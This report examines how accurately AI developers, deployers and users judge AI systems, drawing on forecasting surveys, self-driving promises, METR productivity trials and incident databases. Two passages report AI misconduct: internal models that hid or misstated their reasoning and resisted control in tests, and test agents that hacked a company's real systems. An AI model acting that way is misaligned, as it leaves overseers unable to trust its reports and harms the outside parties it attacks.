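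People can be optimistic about AI without building it. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that includes *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records at predicting world events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026 to a question much like Pew's. It found that 69.8% of the superforecasters, 57.5% of the AI experts and 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years. The superforecasters' greater optimism is unlikely to come from a financial stake in AI or attachment to something they built. The public's figure is far above Pew's 17%, perhaps because people who agree to make regular forecasts about AI are unusually interested in it.

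These surveys measured hopes for society, not how often any particular system works, and presumably few respondents were thinking of a system they had built. Experts can expect AI to do the country a lot of good and still not trust its answers. When Pew asked a question closer to reliability, 70% of experts were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, compared with 66% of the public.

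### Doubts inside the companies

Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believe it is possible to release their strongest internal models safely. Mills cited more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said that the models had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests and that the most advanced ones sometimes concealed their reasoning or gave a misleading account of it.

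Some staff think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Several employees told Mills they felt executives were out of touch with how serious the risks were, and researchers feared executives would put profit before safety. Feynman found a similar division between engineers and managers on the Shuttle, though Mills's sources gave no numbers that anyone could later check.

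OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, that the company's responsibility starts in training, and that it may slow down or hold back even when this is costly. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed training a recent model to allow more security work.

The article can't show what share of the staff have these doubts, because its two dozen anonymous sources aren't a representative sample. Worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones. The companies' leaders don't all sound complacent in public, either. Mills quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praising a proposal by the company's chief scientist for limits on AI development across the industry. Anthropic's head of alignment research, whose job is to make models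 behave as intended, has warned that development is becoming too fast for the company to keep safe.

The article is still good evidence that working for a developer doesn't make everyone confident in its products. But these employees are worried largely because the models can do so much. A mathematician at Anthropic used one of the unreleased models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove for more than 150 years.

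### Self-driving cars

Executives set many deadlines for self-driving cars. In August 2016, Ford said it would have a car with no steering wheel or pedals in commercial service by 2021. Two months later, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said one of its cars would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. General Motors planned to launch a driverless taxi service in 2019. In April 2019, Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. None of this happened on time, and Ford and General Motors have since given up their robotaxi plans.

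On January 1, 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published predictions about self-driving cars, AI, robotics and space travel, with dates running to 2050, and began keeping score. Brooks (2022) explains in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* that he was reacting to immense hype, which had people fearing that truck drivers would soon lose their jobs and hoping that roads would soon be safe. Brooks has spent decades building robots, so experience as a developer evidently doesn't always make people too confident. Even so, Brooks (2026) judged that his predictions were a little too optimistic overall.

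Driverless taxis have arrived, but years later and in far fewer places than executives had promised. In 2023, the authorities ordered some robotaxis off the streets after the vehicles had caused traffic jams, obstructed emergency crews and injured people. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) treated this as vindication for the sceptics, which was premature. The main order applied to Cruise, a General Motors company, while its rival Waymo kept operating and by 2025 was carrying paying passengers in driverless cars in several US cities.

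A successful demonstration shows what a car can do but says very little about how dependable it is. American drivers are involved in roughly one death for every 80 million miles. If a fleet of driverless cars causes *r* deaths per mile on average, the chance that it covers *n* miles without a death is about

e^(−*rn*).

Los Angeles to New York is about 2,800 miles by road. A car a thousand times as dangerous as a human driver would cause one death every 80,000 miles, so it would have an e^(−0.035), or about 97%, chance of making the trip without killing anyone. If Tesla had managed the drive in 2017, it would have been a fine engineering achievement, but it would have provided almost no evidence that the car was safe enough to sell as a taxi. To be 95% confident that a fleet is at least as safe as human drivers, a developer would need about 240 million miles without a death. An executive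 who has just had a smooth ride in a prototype could easily and sincerely think the work was nearly finished.

Promises like these aren't a fair sample of what developers believed, and they don't show what the engineers privately expected. Journalists remember the most spectacular ones, and the executives were also raising money, selling cars and competing for engineers, so some of the dates were probably strategic misrepresentation.

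AI experts still expect more from driverless trucks than the public does. In Pew's survey, 62% of the experts and 33% of the public thought AI would lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers within 20 years. That timescale is much more cautious than the ones predicted in 2016, and the experts may prove right.

### Researchers and superforecasters

AI researchers answering surveys have been much less likely than executives to predict early dates. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 researchers when AI would reach a list of milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* later compared the answers with events. The researchers had predicted six milestones too early and six too late. Only one outcome fell outside their 90% ranges, when AI failed to beat people at the video game *Angry Birds* by the date they had been nearly sure it would. One miss in twelve is about what well-calibrated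 90% ranges should produce. The software project leaders who gave "90% sure" ranges did far worse.

Forecasters then underestimated how quickly language models would improve. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, a collection of competition problems. By the second year, the AI experts were better calibrated, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

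The Forecasting Research Institute organised a larger comparison in 2022, a tournament for 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects including AI, climate change and nuclear weapons. Three years later, the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

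| What AI achieved | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underrated AI, the specialists less so. The same rapid improvement in language models lay behind all four results, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

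The tournament also included specialists in climate technology, whose forecasts are a useful check on the AI experts' apparent success. The climate specialists' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The specialists' forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide captured directly from the air was 60 times the actual amount, and the superforecasters' was 32 times.

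In both fields, the specialists were more optimistic than the superforecasters about the technology they knew best. This made their forecasts more accurate for AI, which advanced quickly, but less accurate for hydrogen and carbon capture, which advanced slowly. Two climate questions are too few to establish a rule, but specialists may lean towards optimism about their own field regardless of how fast it advances. If so, the AI experts' better record is partly luck. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend.

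### The latest results

Forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median survey forecasts with the best results at the end of that year. For FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 points too low.

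Forecasts for 2026 did worse. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares several groups' predictions with what happened. Todd had predicted 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, but AI reached 94% by September. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on a set of hard programming problems by 2030. Todd puts the best result at 53% by the end of 2025.

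One year-end forecast was nearly met before the survey closed. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the longest software task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In April and May 2026, the institute's panel predicted what the highest such estimate would be by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, METR published an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

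The largest errors were in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem as important as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. AI solved one of the seven in September 2026. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) had found the institute's experts more optimistic, with a median 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of these problems by 2040. The 2026 solution fits that forecast, but it came about a year into a window of some 15 years, and few of the experts can have thought it likely to come so early.

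Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, that experts did somewhat better, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His ranking isn't neutral, because he had argued publicly for fast progress and chose which predictions to compare. But the panel's forecasts were on record in advance, and their errors were large. Most forecasters did correctly expect that AI would have had no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

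### Forecasts from inside the companies

Company leaders predicted much faster progress than the experts on the institute's panel. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in early 2025 that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Elon Musk had expected AI to be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025.

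Todd reckons that a listener could have corrected for the leaders' optimism fairly easily by assuming that anything they promised in six months would take six to eighteen months. The record is worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks famous predictions. Only one of the five predictions it had settled by August 2026 came true, the one about a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included Musk's prediction, Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

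The website's assessment differs from Todd's partly because they score lateness differently. If something happens a year after its predicted date, the website counts the prediction as a miss, while Todd counts it as a small error in a roughly correct forecast. The website's method would be more useful to a company that hired fewer programmers because of the prediction. However, the website covers only five predictions, and they are the most prominent ones, which are probably also among the boldest.

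Anthropic has gone further than its competitors by making an official forecast. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the company's March 2025 advice to the US government, in which Anthropic expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic defined powerful AI as AI that equals or surpasses Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology and engineering. The article's author was sceptical. As of December 2026, the forecast period has a few months left. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis strongly supports Anthropic's forecast, but mathematics is only one of the disciplines.

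All of these forecasts were about AI in general. The closest thing to a scored forecast by lab staff about their own system comes from OpenAI. In October 2025, The Information reported that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had predicted that OpenAI would have AI that could do intern-level research by September 2026. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached this goal. Its target date for a more capable AI researcher is March 2028.

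If OpenAI's verdict is right, the forecast was accurate to the month. But the company made the prediction, decided what counted as an intern and judged the result. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* gives OpenAI's definition as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a success rate, so a system that completed such tasks half the time and one that completed nearly all of them could both qualify. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that OpenAI's figure of 3.1 workdays measures how much work the company hands to its agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

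A forecast about one's own project is partly a plan. OpenAI could put more people and computers on the task as September approached, and it could choose when to declare success. The students who mispredicted when they would finish their theses had some of the same control, but a university decided whether they had submitted one.

No one yet seems to have published scored forecasts of how often a model would fail when customers use it, though staff at AI labs may well make such forecasts internally.

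### Ability, dependability and misuse

The robotaxi promises were too optimistic and most of the benchmark forecasts were too pessimistic, but they predicted different things. A benchmark score measures how many problems a system can solve, while a robotaxi's launch date depends on how rarely the system fails, because one serious failure can outweigh thousands of successful trips.

Suppose a task has 20 steps, and a mistake at any step ruins it. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of its tasks. If the next model gets each step right 99% of the time, it will complete 82%. A researcher who had expected only a small improvement would have badly underrated the new model. But a sales director would badly overrate the same model by offering it as a replacement for someone who completes 99% of these tasks. To match that person,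 it would need to get each step right about 99.95% of the time.

In one year, the developer of the discharge-letter program could underestimate the program's abilities, overstate its accuracy and rightly worry about its misuse. Its researchers might expect the program to handle only routine patients, then find that it can write up a complicated transplant. The company might still advertise 99% accuracy to hospitals that will get 96%. Its security staff might fear that criminals will use the program to forge medical records for insurance claims. A survey question about whether staff were "confident in the product" would combine these separate judgments into one answer.

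Some of the company leaders' wrong predictions fit this distinction. Altman's date for putting agents to work in ordinary jobs was too early, and that work requires more dependability than solving a set of problems once. The prediction that came true was about an exam. But executives made the robotaxi promises, while researchers and superforecasters with nothing to sell made most of the benchmark forecasts, so the difference may depend more on who made the predictions than on what they predicted.

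The sales figures don't fit so well. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but according to Todd they had reached $100 billion by July. Customers bought AI this quickly even though the best systems still failed at many long tasks. That may be because much of the work is easy to check. A programmer can discard one bad answer in five and ask again, which a passenger can't do with a car journey.

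## Do deployers and users judge AI systems more accurately?

Users overrate AI systems too. In experiments, people have overestimated how often a language model's answers were right, and programmers have thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. Those experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and AI has improved a great deal since. Deployers are better placed to judge because they can count results over thousands of cases. But some count whatever is easiest, and most have already paid for the system by the time they do.

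### Can people tell when a chatbot is wrong?

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 301 people in the United States. Each participant read 40 questions with a language model's answers, usually with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. About two-thirds of the participants got multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, answered by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. The rest got trivia questions answered by a small version of GPT-4o. The models got between 50% and 63% of the questions right.

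People generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. For GPT-3.5, when the researchers grouped people's confidence ratings by level, the ratings differed from actual accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average. Given one right answer and one wrong answer, people rated the right one higher only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, so the models' explanations left out useful information about how reliable the answers were.

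Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better at judging the model's answers on it.

The researchers' choice of questions probably accounts for some of the overconfidence. They wanted questions spread evenly between high and low model confidence, so they included many more hard ones than a random sample would contain. Even someone who knew exactly how often GPT-3.5 was normally right would have overestimated its accuracy on this set. The difficulty in telling right answers from wrong ones is harder to explain this way.

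Steyvers and colleagues then had the models open their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence followed the wording closely. To estimate the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal confidence, the researchers kept only the ratings where the two happened to agree. In that subset, people's confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

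They still didn't answer more of the multiple-choice questions correctly, because they didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. A warning is more useful to someone who can check the answer, such as a doctor who can look up the dose, than to a patient who can't.

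An AI's stated confidence also has to be accurate. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The researchers scripted the advice to be right half the time. When the label matched whether the advice was right, participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points. When the label was misleading, accuracy rose by only 2 points, and participants tended to follow wrong advice labelled high confidence.

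Real systems would probably help less than the 20 points suggests, because a label counted as fitting only if confident advice was right and unconfident advice was wrong. No real model's confidence matches its accuracy that closely. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that commercial models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. Their stated confidence would therefore mislead users most on hard questions, where users need the most help.

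### Programmers who thought they were faster

In a trial for METR in early 2025, AI tools slowed down experienced programmers who believed the tools had sped them up (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The 16 programmers worked on large open-source projects and had been on their project for an average of five years.

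The programmers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether to allow AI on each task. The programmers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

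The table shows the results for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI:

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast | 76 |
| Programmers' belief afterwards | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The confidence interval for the measured result ran from 102 to 139 minutes, so the true slowdown could have been tiny or twice as large as the measured one. In either case, everyone had wrongly expected a speedup. The programmers changed their own estimate by only 4 minutes after doing the work.

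They didn't notice partly because a programmer does each task only once, with or without AI, and so can't compare the two times. Screen recordings showed that, with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They used the time saved to write instructions for the AI, wait for it and check its work. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Some said working with AI took less effort. People may mistake easier work for faster work, though the trial didn't test this.

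The programmers did have some idea of where AI would help. It didn't slow them down on tasks where they had forecast a time saving of a third or more, and it slowed them down most where they had forecast the smallest savings. The students who predicted their thesis dates showed the same mixture of skill and error.

This trial is the closest to a direct comparison between people who build AI and people who use it. The 54 machine-learning experts included staff at leading AI labs as well as academics. They had a detailed description of the study and an offer of money for an accurate forecast, yet they were off by 57 percentage points, compared with 43 for the programmers. That gap is consistent with developers overrating AI more than users do, but working on AI doesn't seem to explain the experts' error, because the 34 economists, mostly academics with no AI to sell, were off by 58 points.

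A simpler explanation is that both groups of experts relied on earlier research. Two previous experiments had found that AI made people 21% and 56% faster at coding, but on artificial tasks. Reference class forecasting would have failed here too, because the available studies weren't similar enough to the new one.

The trial had only sixteen participants, and AI could help them less than it could help most programmers because they knew their projects so well. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant found the result plausible for that kind of task and the tools of the time, but expected people to misinterpret it. The participant felt faster with AI by the time of writing, but was less sure of that feeling because of the trial.

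### What METR measured later

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reported results for 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. With AI, the returning programmers took 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the other 47 took 4% less (confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more).

Neither result rules out zero time savings, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger than it measured. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, even for pay, so the trial lost some of the people who expected the most from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also reduced participation. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours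 without it.

METR's November 2026 pilot, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoided this problem by letting every participant use AI. Researchers randomly assigned participants either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. The Fable 5 group reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, making it 1.8 times as fast. The pilot covered a single task and didn't compare either model with having no AI. Still, the slowdown of early 2025 is over, and a programmer who feels faster with AI today is probably right.

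It is less clear whether programmers know *how much* faster AI makes them. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked how much more valuable AI made their work, respondents gave median answers of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed and value can differ because AI makes some unimportant jobs very quick. For example, a researcher might spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken a week, but that nobody much needed.

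METR had some reasons to think these answers were too high. Seven people claimed on at least two questions that AI had made their work ten or more times as valuable. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Respondents also recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time of the first trial, which found a slowdown. Both findings could be correct, since the survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, but the mismatch gives some reason to doubt the survey answers. The first trial remained the only study METR knew of that had compared people's beliefs about their productivity with the results of a field experiment on the same people.

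### Does knowing or using AI make people too confident?

People who know a lot about AI may be worse at judging how well they do with its help. In *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser*, Daniela Fernandes, Robin Welsch and colleagues gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test and let them use AI. They scored about 3 points higher than people usually do without AI, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Those with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident but judged their scores less accurately. A second study with 452 people had similar results.

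This result counts against the idea that developers' staff judge AI well because they understand it. But the participants were judging their own performance on a test, and an engineer who has spent a month logging a model's mistakes knows how that model fails, which is more specific than knowing how AI works.

METR's own staff know a lot about AI, but they reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. METR leans towards thinking that they were more accurate because they knew about the first trial, but concedes that they may have overcorrected or may do work in which AI helps less. If METR's preferred explanation is right, learning how wrong similar people have been improves people's estimates more than learning about the technology does.

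In the same survey, people who used AI more reported larger gains. Using AI may make people confident in it, confident people may choose to use it more, or heavy users may really gain more. The programmers who refused to work without AI show that confidence leads at least some people to use it.

Programmers' trust in AI has not grown as its use has spread, which suggests that use doesn't simply breed confidence. According to *IACDM* (2026), a paper on methods for AI-assisted programming, Stack Overflow's 2025 survey found that 84% of respondents had adopted AI tools, more than before. But the share who viewed the tools favourably had fallen from over 70% to 60%, and only 3% had high trust in their accuracy. Some of the newer users may have been reluctant from the start, which could lower average opinion without anyone changing their mind. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming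 with AI, notes that the shopping-software company Shopify made AI use "a baseline expectation" for all its staff.

Surveys of the general public can't settle this either. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks in it, while those who had used it tended to recognise its benefits. Using ChatGPT may have shown people its benefits, or people who expected benefits may have been more likely to try it. Telling these explanations apart would require following the same people over time or giving some of them access at random. In its first trial, METR did question the same 16 programmers before and after they used AI, and their confidence hardly changed.

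Members of the public don't trust chatbots blindly either. Enock and Margetts surveyed 2,002 British adults for *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026). Between 63% and 70% trusted chatbots' accuracy at least somewhat on subjects such as health, law and elections, but on most subjects respondents trusted experts, online searches, and friends and family more. These answers don't show whether people overrate chatbots, because "somewhat" doesn't correspond to a particular success rate.

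### What employers count

A company with a thousand programmers can see averages that no individual programmer can, but whether this gives it an accurate view of AI depends on what it counts. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. A manager who counted code could therefore greatly overestimate how much AI had increased the output of finished software.

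Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar gap at 718 firms. They compared firms that adopted AI at different times, which is more convincing than comparing one firm before and after adoption. Coding became more productive, but the gains didn't fully carry over into finished software. After firms adopted AI agents, which can carry out whole coding tasks, their staff took longer to review new code and sent more of it back for revision.

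*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 programmers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output using AI. The number of code changes proposed per programmer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed didn't rise. Its managers could fairly have called this a success. But programmers can meet such a target by splitting one change into two, which is why Becker and colleagues had avoided using such counts. The steady share of reversals is somewhat reassuring, but it still means about twice as many reversals in total, and it doesn't include faulty changes that nobody has noticed.

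Other records suggest that the faults may come later. *Vibe Coding* reports data from the software company Faros AI on 22,000 programmers. Their individual gains lasted, but time spent on review, bugs per programmer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster. These increases may be less serious than they sound, since a firm that goes from two bugs to six has tripled its bugs but may still be better off. Faros also sells software for monitoring programmers' work, so it benefits when managers worry about problems they can't see.

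Even with very good access to a company's records, an evaluator may only be able to give a wide range of estimates. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which both develops its models and uses them heavily. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, though the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't fully check the result.

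A deployer with a narrower question can test the system on its own work. Epoch AI did this with six models in November 2026. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. Epoch couldn't have learned from that index whether the models were good enough for its work.

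### Deployers who changed their minds

In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it was cutting 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank claimed the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The bank workers' union replied that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that it hadn't properly considered whether it still needed the jobs, and let the staff keep them.

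The bank had records of every call, but its employees understood the situation better because they answered the phones. They also had jobs to protect, so managers may have found their warnings easy to dismiss, even though having a stake in the outcome doesn't make someone wrong.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, took longer to change course. In February 2024, it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI's technology was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents, and that customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

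Klarna was preparing to sell shares to the public during much of this period, and a company that looks good at using AI may attract investors. Deployers can therefore have motives for strategic misrepresentation too, and an outsider can't tell whether Klarna's managers believed their early claims. These two cases also don't show how often deployers overrate AI, because firms rarely announce that they have stopped using a disappointing system.

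### What a doctor and a hospital would notice

Suppose the discharge-letter program gets 96% of letters right, and its developer advertises 99%. A doctor who signs 50 letters a month has a 13% chance of getting no bad letters in a given month. If the program were 99% accurate, the chance would be 61%. A month's experience is therefore weak evidence about the overall rate, even for a doctor who catches every error. But the doctor may learn something the developer doesn't know, such as that the program mishandles patients who were transferred from another ward.

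The hospital has far more data. Over 10,000 letters, luck would rarely move the success rate by more than half a percentage point. But the hospital learns only about the errors that someone catches and reports. If doctors catch half of the bad letters and report half of those they catch, the hospital's records will show a failure rate of 4% × ½ × ½, or 1%, and its managers will conclude that the brochure was right.

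A manager who approved the purchase, like the committed users at the bottom of MacKenzie's certainty trough, has little reason to look for the other 300 bad letters. Many hospitals didn't check their sepsis models before using them, but a check needn't be expensive. A doctor with no part in the purchase could compare 500 randomly chosen letters with the patients' notes. The doctor would expect to find about 20 bad letters if the program is 96% accurate, but only about 5 if the brochure is right.

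## What do incident records show about developers' judgment before release?

Incident records list occasions when an AI system caused harm or came close to it. National and international records miss the failures that nobody noticed or reported. The records are useful for learning how systems fail, but they don't show how many failures developers had expected.

### Who reports what

| Record | Who reports | What counts | Size |
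|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone, with editors checking | Harm or near-harm in which an AI system played a part | More than 1,200 incidents by the end of 2025 |
| OECD monitor | Mostly software that scans news stories | Harm, and hazards that could lead to it | Several hundred entries a month in 2025 |
| US crash reports | Carmakers and operators, by federal order | Crashes above a set severity while automation was on or had just been on | Well over 1,000 crashes of cars with automated driving systems by the end of 2025 |
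| US medical device recalls | Mostly manufacturers | Defects or legal violations in authorised devices | 182 recalls of 60 AI devices by late 2024 |
| New legal duties | Developers | Serious incidents, as each law defines them | No public totals yet |

The first two records depend heavily on journalists, so they will probably include a chatbot that insults a celebrity but omit a program that gets a dose wrong in a small hospital. The OECD also counts hazards, so its totals are not comparable with a list of actual harms.

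People who find a fault often don't know where to report it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, including both of these databases and the channels that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run. Some accept only security vulnerabilities, while others accept nearly anything. One form has 7 fields and another has 53. Only 3 of the 12 allow anonymous reports, which matters if the person who saw the failure works for the company responsible.

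The European Union's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but an amendment has postponed the duties for those systems to December 2027 or later, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a similar duty. In California, a law in force since January 2026 gives large AI developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. Losing control of a model counts only if someone is killed or injured, so a company would not have to report a serious loss of control in testing on that ground if nobody was hurt. The office's first public summary is due in 2027.

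### Why counting incidents isn't enough

Suppose a developer says its program will fail once in 10,000 uses. If customers use it 10 million times and it fails 1,000 times, the developer was exactly right, but 1,000 database entries for one product would look terrible. A second developer might make the same promise about a program that customers use only 20,000 times. If 5% of failures reach the database, the two records could look like this:

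| | Uses | Promised failures | Actual failures | Database entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First program | 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Second program | 20,000 | 2 | 200 | 10 |

A program could fail a hundred times as often as its developer promised and still have only a fifth as many entries in an incident database as another program. Counting entries would make it look five times safer. To correct the mistake, a researcher would need to know how often people used each program and what share of failures they reported, and the public databases rarely contain either figure.

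The first US crash reports on driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a human supervises, are hard to compare between companies. The road safety regulator, NHTSA, published about ten months of these reports in June 2022, and Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 crashes. But Tesla had many of these cars on the road, and they sent crash data to the company automatically, while other carmakers might hear about a crash only if a customer complained. NHTSA warned that it didn't know how many miles each company's cars had driven.

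The number of recorded incidents also depends on how hard people look for them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that after OpenAI's test agents attacked another company in July 2026, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. One of the Anthropic incidents happened in January, but the company didn't find it until August. A chart of incidents by disclosure date would show a surge that summer, partly because companies had searched old records.

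Even what counts as one incident is arbitrary. A database could reasonably record the July attack, in which hundreds of agents took part, as a single incident or as one for each system they broke into.

### Comparing statements with outcomes

A better method compares what a developer said beforehand with what happened. The statement needs a date and, ideally, a rate or a probability. The researcher also needs to know how often the system had a chance to fail, and should get the count of failures from someone other than the developer.

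Many public assurances are too vague to show whether developers overrated their systems. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* describes a complaint in which Florida disputes OpenAI's assurances, including that safety is "core to our mission". Florida cites an international study by broadcasters that found errors or misrepresentations in about 45% of chatbots' answers about world events. That figure can't show that the statement about OpenAI's mission was false, because the statement didn't imply any particular error rate.

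A developer's assurance can differ from the outcome for several reasons. The staff may have looked at the evidence and drawn the wrong conclusion (a *mistaken belief*), or relied on an *untested assumption*. They may have known about the danger and gone ahead (an *accepted risk*). Or the company may have made a *misleading statement* that some of its staff had reason to doubt. Mistaken beliefs and untested assumptions are the best evidence of overconfidence. An accepted risk is evidence of overconfidence only if the staff underestimated the risk, and a misleading statement may come from people who judged the system accurately.

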